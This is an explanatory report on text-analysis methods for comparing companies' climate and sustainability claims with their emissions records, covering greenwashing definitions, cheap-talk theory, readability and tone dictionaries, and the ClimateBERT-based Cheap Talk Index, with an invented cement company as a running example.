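# Measuring the gap between corporate responsibility talk and performance with text analysis

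## What the gap between talk and performance is, and what measuring it takes

Companies write extensively about their own conduct in annual reports, sustainability reports, climate plans and pledges. Researchers in finance, accounting and computer science use text analysis to score these documents, mostly for vague or flattering language, and compare the scores with records of what the companies did. Most of this work concerns climate change, where conduct can be measured by greenhouse gas emissions. Whether talk matches performance is now also a question for companies that develop artificial intelligence. They publish policies and test reports on the safety of their models, but there is no agreed measure of their conduct comparable to emissions.

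Take an invented company, Halden Cement. In its annual report Halden promises to "work towards a sustainable future", and over the same year its emissions rise from 4.0 to 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Turning the mismatch into a measurement takes three parts:

- A talk score is a number computed from Halden's own texts. Suppose the report contains 20 climate commitments, meaning statements in which Halden binds itself to an action or target, and 15 of them give no amount, date or named action. The share of vague commitments is 75%.
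- A performance measure is a number for what Halden did, ideally from a source other than Halden. Here it is a 10% rise in emissions.
- A comparison rule connects the two, since 75% of one thing and 10% of another mean little side by side.

Researchers compare talk with performance in several ways. They can test across many companies whether those with vaguer reports also have faster-growing emissions. They can also put both measures on the same scale, for instance by ranking companies on each, and subtract performance from talk to get a gap score. *Measuring climate credibility?* (Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, 2026) instead uses a ratio, the Emissions-to-Talk Index. It divides a company's emissions growth over a year by the frequency of climate language in its executives' parts of the previous year's earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Claim checking compares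 each statement with evidence about that statement alone, without using totals.

The choice of measure can change whether a company appears to have improved. If Halden's cement output grew by 15% in the year its emissions grew by 10%, its emissions per tonne of cement fell by about 4%. If Halden sold a kiln to a competitor, its reported emissions would drop even if the kiln kept burning the same fuel. Chortareas and colleagues warn about both cases. They also warn that their index measures talk by counting climate phrases, which may appear in promises, remarks about flood risk or descriptions of current operations. They therefore describe the index by how it is calculated and decline to call a high value greenwashing.

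### Greenwashing and related terms

Greenwashing means misleading the public about environmental performance or effort. Definitions differ on whether it must be deliberate. In *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey of 61 works on automated text analysis, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) start from a dictionary definition that implies intent, but concede that many cases result from error or poor communication by companies trying to report properly. EU supervisors do not require intent. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024) applies the word whenever sustainability statements or actions "do not clearly and fairly reflect" the underlying profile of a company or financial product. Intent and negligence may make the offence more serious, but greenwashing can occur without either. The report also lists vague, partial, selective and false information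 among the ways to mislead. A high share of vague commitments is therefore closer to being evidence of greenwashing under the supervisors' definition than under the dictionary's.

A company can also mislead without writing anything vague or false. Halden might correctly report its office recycling, paper use and canteen waste but leave out the kilns. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) call this selective disclosure in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*. A company publishes many relatively unimportant indicators and withholds the important ones, which leaves too good an impression. Their journal article, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, which Marquis and colleagues attribute to the closer scrutiny such companies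 face. A text analysis program can analyze only what Halden's report contains, so to find an omission it needs a list of what the report should have contained.

Greenhushing is when a company says less about its sustainability work than it could. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) compared sustainability audits of 31 small rural tourism businesses in England's Peak District with their websites, and found that they communicated only 30% of the sustainability actions they practised. *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing* (Khan, Acuti and colleagues) compared the online content of 300 hotels with their sustainability ratings, and found that greenhushing was widespread, especially among the less sustainable hotels. In interviews, 16 marketers in service businesses attributed this caution to fear of being accused of greenwashing and a lack of confidence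 in their own practices. Greenhushing makes changes in talk scores over time harder to interpret. If companies learn that researchers and regulators are scoring their promises, some will stop making them, and the scores will improve without any change in conduct.

Safety-washing means presenting an AI developer or its work as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, although a commenter recalled hearing it among people working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to pass their projects off as safety work. *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some ways of doing this. A company can adopt whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or set up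 a safety team and feature it in publicity but give it little power.

A reply to *Beware safety-washing* raises the main difficulty in applying the climate methods to AI safety. The commenter argued that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the accusation of safety-washing could be used against people who simply favour a different approach. The post's author agreed that this was a danger, but doubted that the right approach to climate or to humane food is as well known as the reply implied.

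### What a gap can reflect

Suppose Halden promised in 2020 to cut its emissions by 20% within five years, and they rose. The managers may never have meant to cut them, the communications department may have chosen a round number that no engineer had costed, or Halden may have ordered a cleaner kiln from a supplier that then went bankrupt. The promise and the emissions record are the same in all three cases, so even a perfectly accurate classifier cannot distinguish deceit from careless wording or an honest plan that failed. An investigator would need budgets, internal correspondence, dated investment decisions, or the findings of a regulator or a court.

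Such evidence exists for a few companies. Calamai and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a prominent case of deliberately manipulated data, but say such cases are not the norm. They also report that no dataset of verified greenwashing cases exists, so researchers train and test their programs on stand-ins such as vagueness, tone or topic. Nobody has checked how well these stand-ins identify proven cases.

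*Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025), a paper on the economics of sustainability claims, cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which a substantial share of firms missed their climate targets or quietly abandoned them, with little response from markets or the media. Comparing a company's successive reports can show whether it explained why it missed a target or simply deleted the target from the next year's report. Deleting a target is some evidence, though weak, of what the managers intended when they set it.

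### Two meanings of cheap talk

Climate researchers have borrowed the term "cheap talk" from game theory and changed its meaning. In economics it means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. Rayco has a demanding job that suits someone of high ability and an undemanding one that suits someone of low ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

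Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate a little, and found that she can communicate only a range. In a standard worked example, Sally's ability lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she would like Rayco to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Exact figures are useless, because Sally would inflate them to offset any discount Rayco applied. Suppose instead that Rayco takes "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above 0.3. Its best guesses are the midpoints of those ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she would like Rayco to guess 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she is indifferent between the two words. A less able Sally would find "high" too big an exaggeration, and a more able one would find "low" too modest, so each picks the true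 word. If b is the amount by which she wants to exaggerate, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2b. At b = 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, and the talk carries no information.

A company would like investors to think it clean whether or not it is, so on the simplest version of cheap-talk theory, investors should ignore its environmental claims. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* presents a model in which such claims can still be informative. A company knows both its sustainability and its future cash flow, and wants the highest share price. Some investors pay extra for sustainability and others care only about money. In one equilibrium, companies with good enough sustainability make the claim more often when their cash flow is going to be poor. Investors then read the claim as good news about sustainability and bad news about money, the premium and the discount cancel out, and a company gains nothing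 by lying. In data from US earnings calls, one standard deviation more sustainability talk went with about 10% lower earnings growth and 1.5% lower sales growth over two years. That fits the model, but it would also fit managers changing the subject when business is bad.

A promise also raises the question of whether the speaker will keep it. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" is self-committing when two friends want to eat together. Halden's promise to cut emissions mostly isn't, because once customers believe it, Halden benefits whether or not it makes the cuts. Economists contrast such promises with signals that are too expensive for a poor performer to imitate. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on how to measure greenwashing, classes decommissioning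 a coal boiler as costly and publishing a net-zero pledge as costless.

In the climate text literature, cheap talk means vague talk. *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) defines its Cheap Talk Index as the share of a company's climate commitments that are non-specific. This differs from cheap talk in the sense of statements that cost nothing to make. "Net zero by 2050" has an amount and a date, but printing it is free, and most of the managers who print it will have retired before anyone can check. "We will work towards a sustainable future" is vague, but it may come from managers who are already spending money and whose lawyers removed the figures.

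We might expect some overlap if someone penalizes companies for breaking their promises. A specific promise is easier to check, so breaking it should bring a larger penalty, and companies that don't mean to deliver should prefer to stay vague. But the muted response to missed targets suggests that often nobody penalizes them.

### The texts and the emissions figures

Researchers score several kinds of document. An annual report contains the financial accounts and exposes a company to legal liability for what it says there. A sustainability report is separate and traditionally voluntary, and the company has more freedom over its content. Many companies organise their climate reporting around the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the TCFD with the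 G20 in 2015. Under the recommendations, companies should describe how they govern climate risk, how it affects their strategy, how they manage it, and which metrics and targets they use. The recommendations began as voluntary guidance, and as Calamai and colleagues describe, newer standards from the International Sustainability Standards Board are replacing them, while the EU has made its own standards mandatory for companies subject to its law.

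Emissions come in three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as Halden's kilns and trucks.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam the company buys.
- Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from suppliers to customers. For an oil company most emissions fall here, because its customers burn the fuel.

The boundaries between scopes affect measured performance. If Halden hands its deliveries to an outside haulier, the trucks' emissions move from Scope 1 to Scope 3, and a study that uses only the first two scopes records an improvement. Many companies do not report Scope 3, so data providers estimate the missing figures. The data that Bingler and colleagues use distinguish reported figures from estimated ones. This is useful because an estimate based on a company's industry and size reflects little of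 that company's own efforts.

Reported figures are not fully independent of the company's talk either, because the company supplies them. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* cites work by Cohen and colleagues that found US public firms systematically misstated their Scope 1 emissions. Some researchers therefore add outside records, such as the incidents that the data company RepRisk collects from negative news. Chortareas and colleagues point out that these records depend on media coverage and the provider's classification rules, and are not legal findings.

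### F1, Krippendorff's alpha and panel regression

The F1 score measures how well a classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, reproduces labels given by people. Suppose 1,000 commitments include 100 that people labelled vague. The program flags 80 as vague, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

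Accuracy would be misleading here because a program that labelled every commitment specific would be right 900 times out of 1,000 but have an F1 score of 0 for the vague ones.

Calculating F1 assumes that the human labels are correct, so it matters whether people agree on them. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement as 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It equals 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. If two coders label 100 commitments, agree on 80, and each use "vague" and "specific" about equally often, they would be expected to disagree on about half by chance, so alpha is about 0.6. If each coder instead labels only 10 commitments vague, and never the same ones, they still agree on 80, all of them specific, but alpha is about −0.1 because they have no shared idea of what "vague" means. A common rule of thumb is to aim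 for at least 0.8 and treat anything under 0.67 as unreliable. Calamai and colleagues give low agreement among coders as one reason to distrust reported results on tasks that require judgement, such as separating specific commitments from vague ones.

Panel regression tests whether talk and performance move together across many companies observed over several years. Bingler and colleagues relate emissions growth to their index with an equation that amounts to:

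emissions growth = constant + β × talk score + country effect + sector-by-year effect + error

The coefficient β is the difference in emissions growth associated with a one-unit difference in the talk score. The "effects" are fixed effects, which are separate constants for each group. With a constant for every sector in every year, the regression compares cement makers in 2019 with other cement makers in 2019, so a building slump that hits all of them cannot produce a spurious link between talk and emissions. Adding a constant for every company compares Halden in one year with Halden in other years, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same about the company, including its house style and the kind of plant it runs.

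The choice between industry and company effects can decide the result. Chortareas and colleagues tested whether companies with a high Emissions-to-Talk Index borrow a smaller share of their debt from banks. With industry and year effects, the coefficient was −0.0961 with a p-value of 0.016, meaning that if no relation existed, a coefficient at least that far from zero would turn up by chance less than 2% of the time. With company and year effects, on the same observations, it shrank to −0.0178 with a p-value of 0.738. Most of the apparent relation came from lasting differences between companies. But company effects are not always the better choice, because they discard those lasting differences, which may be what a study of greenwashing is meant to measure. If Halden writes equally vague reports every year while its emissions climb at a steady 10%, it adds nothing to an estimate of β that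 uses company effects.

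## Counting words and measuring style

The oldest way to calculate a talk score is to count words. A researcher chooses a dictionary, a list of terms such as "carbon" and "emissions", counts how often they appear in a report, and divides by the report's total word count so that length alone doesn't raise the score. Calamai and colleagues trace the search for climate text in company documents back to Doran and Quinn. Doran and Quinn searched for hand-picked keywords in 10-K filings from 1995 to 2008, the annual reports that listed US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

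That count measures how much a company writes about climate. To measure how it writes, researchers add more word lists and a formula or two. Tone is usually the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by length. Certainty compares firm words such as "always" with hedges such as "may". Readability formulas disregard meaning and penalise long sentences and long words. A popular one is the Fog index, which gives roughly the years of schooling a reader needs:

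Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Suppose Halden Cement writes:

> Halden is proud of its strong progress towards a sustainable future. We believe our innovative kilns may significantly reduce carbon emissions. Emissions rose last year because of temporary operational difficulties.

The passage has 30 words in three sentences. Small dictionaries invented for the example give these scores:

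| Measure | What the program counts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate content | sustainable, carbon, emissions (twice) | 4/30 = 13.3% |
| Tone | positive: proud, strong, progress, innovative; negative: difficulties | (4 − 1)/30 = 10% |
| Hedging | believe, may | 2/30 = 6.7% |
| Fog index | 10 words per sentence; 8 long words, or 26.7% | 0.4 × (10 + 26.7) ≈ 14.7 |

The only hard fact in the passage is that emissions rose, and it barely affects the scores. "Rose" is on none of the lists, and "emissions" adds the same amount to climate content whether Halden hopes to reduce them or admits that they went up. A simple count also ignores context, so it includes "climate" in "the investment climate" and "sustainability" in "the sustainability of public debt" unless the researcher excludes those phrases.

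Many researchers use ready-made software instead of building their own word lists. DICTION, a program by the communication scholar Roderick Hart, scores texts on optimism, certainty and other qualities. The optimism score adds up words of praise, satisfaction and inspiration and subtracts words of blame, hardship and denial. The standard certainty formula adds points for insistent, sweeping language and subtracts points for numerical terms, on the theory that exact figures narrow a claim. A page of tonnage figures can therefore score lower on certainty than a page of slogans, which is nearly the opposite of what a greenwashing researcher would want.

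### Style and environmental records

Studies usually compare the writing of companies with different environmental records. Cho, Roberts and Patten (2010), in *The language of US corporate environmental disclosure*, applied DICTION to the environmental passages of 10-K filings. As they predicted, worse environmental performers wrote with more optimism and less certainty than better ones. They interpret this as a self-serving bias, in which companies use wording to manage the impression that a poor record makes.

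Part of the certainty result could come from DICTION's treatment of numbers, if poor performers had more spills, fines and clean-up costs to report in figures. The performance measure is also open to question. Cho and colleagues used scores from KLD, a firm that rated companies' social and environmental conduct, and *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) objects that companies' disclosure practices may influence such ratings. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results. If cheerful wording earned companies better ratings, it would have weakened the pattern that Cho and colleagues found, but if frank accounts of pollution earned them worse ratings, that could have helped produce the certainty result.

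*Strategic Environmental Deception* replaces the ratings with the toxic releases that US companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency, divided by sales. It analyses 228,912 conference-call transcripts from 2002 to 2019. In the 20-word window centred on each environmental keyword, a program counts the words that earlier research linked to deception and subtracts the number linked to honesty. Companies with higher toxic releases relative to sales had higher deception scores.

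The word categories come from Larcker and Zakolyukina's *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012). Unlike most greenwashing researchers, they had a record of which statements later turned out to be unreliable. They studied chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies later restated their accounts, and looked for differences in how they had spoken on earlier calls. Their models beat random guessing by 6% to 16%, a real but small improvement. The environmental measure also assumes that managers who are evasive about pollution talk like managers who are evasive about profits.

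Two further tests in *Strategic Environmental Deception* make a coincidence less likely. Between 2011 and 2019 the agency added chemicals to the list that companies must report, and the companies that reported releases of the new chemicals used more of the suspect language. The language was also more common during the year of the releases and the first half of the next year, when outsiders knew little about the actual figures, than in the second half of that next year. Both results fit strategic wording, but they would also fit managers who did not yet have firm numbers, because the dictionary gives the same score to a manager who is hiding the figures and one who doesn't know them.

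Fabrizio and Kim (2019), in *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency*, studied the complexity of companies' language instead of its tone. They used submissions to CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a non-profit that sends companies a climate questionnaire and rates their answers. A questionnaire is useful here because it gives companies less freedom to choose their topics than a sustainability report does. The sample had about 1,000 submissions from more than 50 countries, according to *Faculty Research* from the Gabelli School, the business school where Kim taught. The more unfavourable information companies had to disclose, the more they used long sentences, complex words, technical terms and jargon.

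Bad news also seemed to lower a company's rating by less when the company wrote obscurely, perhaps because raters hesitate to mark a company down for something they can't clearly interpret. If obscure writing improves ratings, the measures of talk and performance are not independent in any study that uses ratings to measure performance.

Gorovaia and Makrominas relied less on raters' opinions by comparing corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports from companies that had committed environmental violations with reports from companies with clean records. They used a word list to measure environmental content. The violators' reports were longer, more positive and less readable. *Does Sustainable Performance Matter for Nonfinancial Disclosure Readability?*, a study of Italian listed companies, similarly found that companies with better environmental performance wrote more readable reports,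 as measured by the Fog index. It found no such relation for social performance or governance.

Tweets are too short for a stable Fog score. In *Corporate Sustainability Communication as "Fake News"* (2023), Oppong-Tawiah and Webster instead scored tweets from companies in two highly polluting industries by their distance from a profile of truthful language and a profile of deceptive language. In a simplified version with two cues, suppose the truthful profile scores 1 for hedging and 5 for detail, and the deceptive profile scores 4 and 1. A tweet that scores 3 for hedging and 2 for detail is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 from the deceptive profile and √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 from the truthful one, so it is classed as closer to deception. Companies with higher greenwashing scores had weaker financial market performance. But a tweet can be close to the deceptive profile only because its writer had no room for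 detail.

In *Detecting Greenwashing Hints in ESG Reports*, Florstedt, Fahlbusch and Sontheimer analysed the passages about transport emissions in 150 reports published by large German companies between 2020 and 2023. Companies that used more positive language tended to have better scores for emissions performance from the data provider Refinitiv (r = 0.47, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is the opposite of what Cho and colleagues found for optimism. Companies that have cut their emissions have good news to report, which makes their language more positive. The Refinitiv score also depends partly on what companies disclose, and it covers all their emissions, not just transport. Florstedt and colleagues found no significant correlation between how positive a report's language was and how specific it was.

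Length is an equally unreliable sign of poor conduct. CPA Ontario's *Style Matters in CSR Reporting*, a digest of accounting research, links longer CSR disclosures to good performance, the opposite of the pattern for violators. The number of words and sentences predicted whether a company performed well or poorly with 81% accuracy. The value of that result depends on the mix of companies, since always guessing "good" would also be 81% accurate if 81% of them were good.

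### From a difference in style to deception

These studies can show that groups of companies with different records write differently on average, but not that a particular report misleads. Even a strong group difference is surprisingly weak evidence about any one report.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies mislead their readers, and 60 of those 100 write in a dense, upbeat style, as do 270 (30%) of the 900 honest companies. The style is twice as common among the misleading companies, and a study of this size would easily detect the difference. But a regulator who opened a case against every company with the style would open 330 cases, 270 of them (82%) against honest companies. Florstedt and colleagues' tone comparison flagged six companies, which they accordingly treat as candidates for closer reading. *The Language of Greenwashing* (2026) also reports limited evidence on whether an upbeat,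 opportunity-focused environmental tone can serve as a warning sign on its own.

Even the group difference may have little to do with deception. A cement maker with forty plants has more to report than a software company with one office, and needs more technical words to do it. Larger companies also have more sites to inspect, so they have more chances to be caught in a violation. That could make violators' reports longer even if every sentence in them were candid. Larger emitters also tend to disclose more about climate. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing companies of similar size in the same industry, but a company that has just paid a fine still has an additional incident to explain.

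Lawyers also affect style, and no database records how much of a report they rewrote. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary language. A lawyer who changes "we will cut emissions" to "we believe we may cut emissions, subject to market conditions" makes the sentence longer, less certain and arguably more honest. Regulators can change the style of many companies' reports at once. In 2010 the SEC issued guidance on how existing disclosure rules apply to climate change, and *The Verbal Tone in Mandatory Environmental Disclosures* found that companies' environmental disclosures scored higher on DICTION's certainty and realism scales afterwards. A researcher comparing filings from 2008 and 2012 could easily mistake the effect of that guidance for a change in candour.

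The style attributed to greenwashing also appears when companies have bad financial news. Energy Digital's *'Greenwashing' and why companies should avoid it* describes research by Melloni and others on integrated reports, which combine financial and sustainability information. When financial performance was weak, the reports were longer, less readable and more optimistic. Gorovaia and Makrominas found the same traits among environmental violators. Companies may write this way about bad news of any kind, in which case a study of pollution and style also needs to account for profits.

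Researchers can separate obfuscation from a difficult subject by comparing a company's language with that of someone who discusses the same subject and has no reason to obscure it. In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (2018), Bushee, Gow and Taylor did this for conference calls, comparing managers with the analysts who question them and want clear answers. If both groups use complicated language, the business is probably complicated. Complexity in the managers' speech beyond what the analysts' speech would predict is more likely to be obfuscation. The study found that information was less evenly spread among investors when this excess was greater, and more evenly spread when the shared complexity was greater. Sustainability reports contain no analysts' questions, so a researcher applying the method to them needs another account of the same events, such as an inspector's report.

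### Where word counts are good enough

Word counts do much better at identifying a text's topic. Calamai and colleagues compare published results for programs that sort climate texts by topic. Some are transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, which use context. Others are classical methods that treat a text as an unordered collection of words. On nearly all the datasets, the classical methods scored less than 20% below the transformers.

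The gap between classical methods and transformers is often much smaller than that. ClimaText is a set of sentences from Wikipedia, 10-K filings and other websites, labelled by whether they concern climate change. On it, a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from each word separately how likely a text is to belong to a category, scored an F1 of 83.4 out of 100, and the better of two transformers scored 86.1. On another dataset, which sorts company sentences by the TCFD's 11 recommendations, a classical method beat the transformers by 0.867 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others, so "kiln" counts for more than "company". The gap was wider on a set of climate tweets sorted into five topics, where the classical method scored 52 and the better transformer 72.

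These classical programs learn their word weights from labelled examples, so they are an improvement on word lists written by hand. But Calamai and colleagues find that keyword methods often do surprisingly well too, because climate topics have distinctive vocabularies (few texts mention "Scope 3" without being about emissions). They criticise researchers for often leaving out such baselines, since a neural network's score of 86 is less impressive when a word counter scores 83.

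A dictionary also takes little computing power to run, and anyone can look up which words produced a score. If Halden disputes its tone score, the researcher can point to "proud", "strong", "progress" and "innovative", and they can debate whether those words belong on the list. This makes word counting a natural first step with unfamiliar documents. Researchers have run keyword counts on OpenAI's website, for example.

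The number of green words a company uses is an unreliable measure of how green it is. *DeepGreen* (2025), which proposes a language-model system for monitoring greenwashing, argues that greenwashing itself biases such counts. A company that exaggerates its environmental work uses more green words, so it gets a better score.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies can also learn what the programs count. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang tested this in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). Because software downloads filings in bulk, they could use download records from the SEC's website to estimate what share of each company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process.

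Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a dictionary of negative words for financial documents. The general-purpose Harvard dictionary that researchers had used before classed words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative, although they are often neutral in financial reports. Investors' programs began to use the new list. After its publication, companies whose reports had many machine readers cut their use of its negative words, relative to negative words from the Harvard dictionary and to companies with fewer machine readers. Better business alone would not easily explain why the decline was concentrated in the words that the new programs counted.

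Cao and colleagues studied financial filings in general, but a sustainability report would be at least as easy to adjust. If Halden replaces "temporary operational difficulties" with "temporary operational factors", the passage's tone score rises from 10% to 13.3% and its Fog index falls from 14.7 to 13.3. By Gorovaia and Makrominas's measures, the passage is now more positive, like a violator's report, and more readable, like a clean company's, even though Halden's emissions have still gone up.

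This makes trends in dictionary scores hard to interpret once the dictionary is public. A fall in negative words after 2011 could mean that companies had less bad news, or that they were avoiding words on the Loughran and McDonald list. Researchers can try to distinguish the two by scoring the same filings with a second list of words that companies have less reason to avoid, as Cao and colleagues did.

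## Classifying vague commitments: the Cheap Talk Index

Word lists can't separate promises from other mentions of emissions, so researchers looking for vague commitments label some paragraphs by hand and train a program to label the rest. The best-known program of this kind for climate text is ClimateBERT, which Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021) described in *ClimateBert*.

### How ClimateBERT learns

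ClimateBERT starts as DistilRoBERTa, a small general-purpose language model with 82 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. To train a model of this type, a program hides random words in ordinary English text, has the model guess them, and adjusts the parameters to make the right words more likely.

Webersinke and colleagues then continued the same training on 2,046,523 paragraphs about climate. About half came from news articles, a quarter from abstracts of research papers, and a quarter from the climate and sustainability reports of more than 600 companies. They also added 235 terms common in climate text to the model's vocabulary. On climate paragraphs held back from training, the model's average error in guessing hidden words (its cross-entropy loss) fell from 2.24 to 1.16, which is roughly like going from choosing among nine equally likely words to choosing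 among three.

After training a model to guess words, researchers turn it into a classifier by adding a small layer that converts its numerical summary of a paragraph into a label. They then fine-tune the classifier, which means training it on paragraphs that people have labelled. For a classifier that detects climate-related text, at least four annotators labelled each of 1,220 paragraphs from company reports, and Webersinke and colleagues settled close votes by discussion.

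The extra climate training helped much less with these practical tasks than with guessing words. On detecting climate-related paragraphs, the best version of ClimateBERT reached an F1 of 0.991, against 0.986 for DistilRoBERTa without the climate training. The gain is half a point out of 100, which Webersinke and colleagues correctly describe as a 35.71% reduction in the error rate. For sorting paragraphs into risks, opportunities and neutral statements, F1 rose from 0.825 to 0.838, less than the typical variation between training runs.

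### From paragraphs to an index

To build the Cheap Talk Index (CTI), Bingler and colleagues run several fine-tuned versions of ClimateBERT over each annual report in sequence. One picks out the paragraphs about climate. Another picks out those that contain a commitment or action, meaning a target for the future or something the company has already done. A specificity classifier then decides whether each paragraph gives "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details". The index is a simple ratio:

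CTI = non-specific climate commitments / all climate commitments

Suppose a later annual report from Halden Cement has 600 paragraphs. The program finds that 40 are about climate, that 10 of those contain commitments or actions, and that 6 of the 10 are non-specific. Halden's CTI is 6/10, or 0.6. The other 30 climate paragraphs don't affect it.

Here is how four invented paragraphs from that report should be labelled under the published definitions:

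| Paragraph | Commitment or action? | Specific? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "By June 2027 we will replace the kiln at our northern plant, which will cut its emissions by 180,000 tonnes a year." | Yes | Yes |
| "Last year we fitted heat-recovery equipment at three plants, saving 40,000 tonnes." | Yes | Yes |
| "We are committed to playing our part in the transition to a low-carbon economy." | Yes | No |
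| "Higher carbon prices could raise our fuel costs." | No | Does not affect the index |

A weakness of the index is that a company can lower its score by describing past work in detail. The heat-recovery paragraph, for example, counts in the denominator even though it isn't a promise. If Halden adds five such paragraphs, its CTI falls from 6/10 to 6/15, or 0.4, even though the report still contains all six vague promises.

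The ratio also ignores quantity. A company that writes two climate commitments, one of them vague, scores 0.5 and looks better than Halden, even if it wrote only two because it does little about climate. The classifiers also run in sequence, so a promise that the climate classifier misses never reaches the other two.

Real paragraphs are often harder to label than the invented ones. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025), who re-tested 29 climate text datasets in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, quote an investment firm that uses "a series of proprietary 'red lines'" to exclude the companies with the worst environmental and social records from its sustainable funds. The paragraph seems specific because it describes a particular practice of a particular firm. But it doesn't define any of the lines, so a reader could not check whether the firm had kept to them. The annotators' instructions include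 no threshold for how much detail a paragraph needs to be labelled specific.

The *Dataset Card for climate_specificity*, which describes the specificity classifier's training data, includes another difficult paragraph as its sample entry. In it, a company defines Scope 3 emissions and lists what its own figure includes, such as lorry transport to its shops and electricity used by franchisees. The annotators labelled the paragraph specific. It contains details about the firm but no amount, date or commitment. The classifier was trained on climate paragraphs of every kind, so it learned to identify specificity partly from definitions and descriptions.

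The training sets are small. Bingler and colleagues trained the specificity classifier on 1,000 paragraphs and tested it on 320. The annotators were the authors themselves and students of finance and sustainable finance at two universities. For the climate classifier, ClimateBERT's *Dataset Card for climate_detection* lists 1,300 training paragraphs and 400 test paragraphs. The developers warn in ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* that the specificity classifier may not perform well on single sentences, so a researcher who splits a report into sentences can't assume that the published scores still apply.

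### What companies disclosed after endorsing the TCFD

Before they built the index, some of the same researchers used ClimateBERT to test whether companies disclose more after they endorse the TCFD's recommendations. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained the model to sort text into the TCFD's four categories: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The training data included more than 17,000 labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They applied the model to six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that endorsed the recommendations, including some from before the recommendations existed.

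Disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between the launch of the recommendations in 2017 and the end of the sample in 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote especially little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need to judge how exposed a company is. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold call this cherry-picking and suggest that many supporters had simply rearranged existing information under the TCFD's headings.

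The TCFD's own review had found an increase of 6.0 points, but it recorded only whether a company disclosed something under each recommendation, and it included companies that had not endorsed the recommendations. Both figures could be right, because one new sentence can change a "no" to a "yes" while barely changing the share of the report that is about climate.

France was the exception. It had required detailed climate-risk reporting from large financial institutions since 2016, and French companies disclosed more overall and gave much more space to strategy and to metrics and targets. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold take this as a reason to make disclosure mandatory. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one country, and French companies may differ from others in ways unrelated to the law.

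The category labels were uncertain. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek re-tested a dataset from the same researchers that sorts report paragraphs into the four TCFD categories and a general one. Their best model reached a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, of only 69 out of 100. Telling the categories apart matters for the finding of cherry-picking, but much less for the finding that overall disclosure hardly rose.

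"Cheap talk" in the 2022 study refers to endorsing the TCFD and then disclosing little, not to vague commitments.

### The trend from 2010 to 2020

Bingler and colleagues calculated the CTI for 14,584 annual reports from companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers large and mid-sized listed companies in developed countries. In an article for investors, they report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while non-specific commitments increased by almost 80% compared with specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

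These figures are changes relative to 2010, so they don't mean that 80% of commitments were vague. Suppose the companies made 100 commitments in 2010, 50 of them vague. If the total grew by 20% and the ratio of vague to specific commitments grew by 80%, they would have made 120 commitments in 2020, about 77 vague and 43 specific. The CTI would have risen from 0.50 to 0.64, and the number of specific commitments would have fallen from 50 to about 43.

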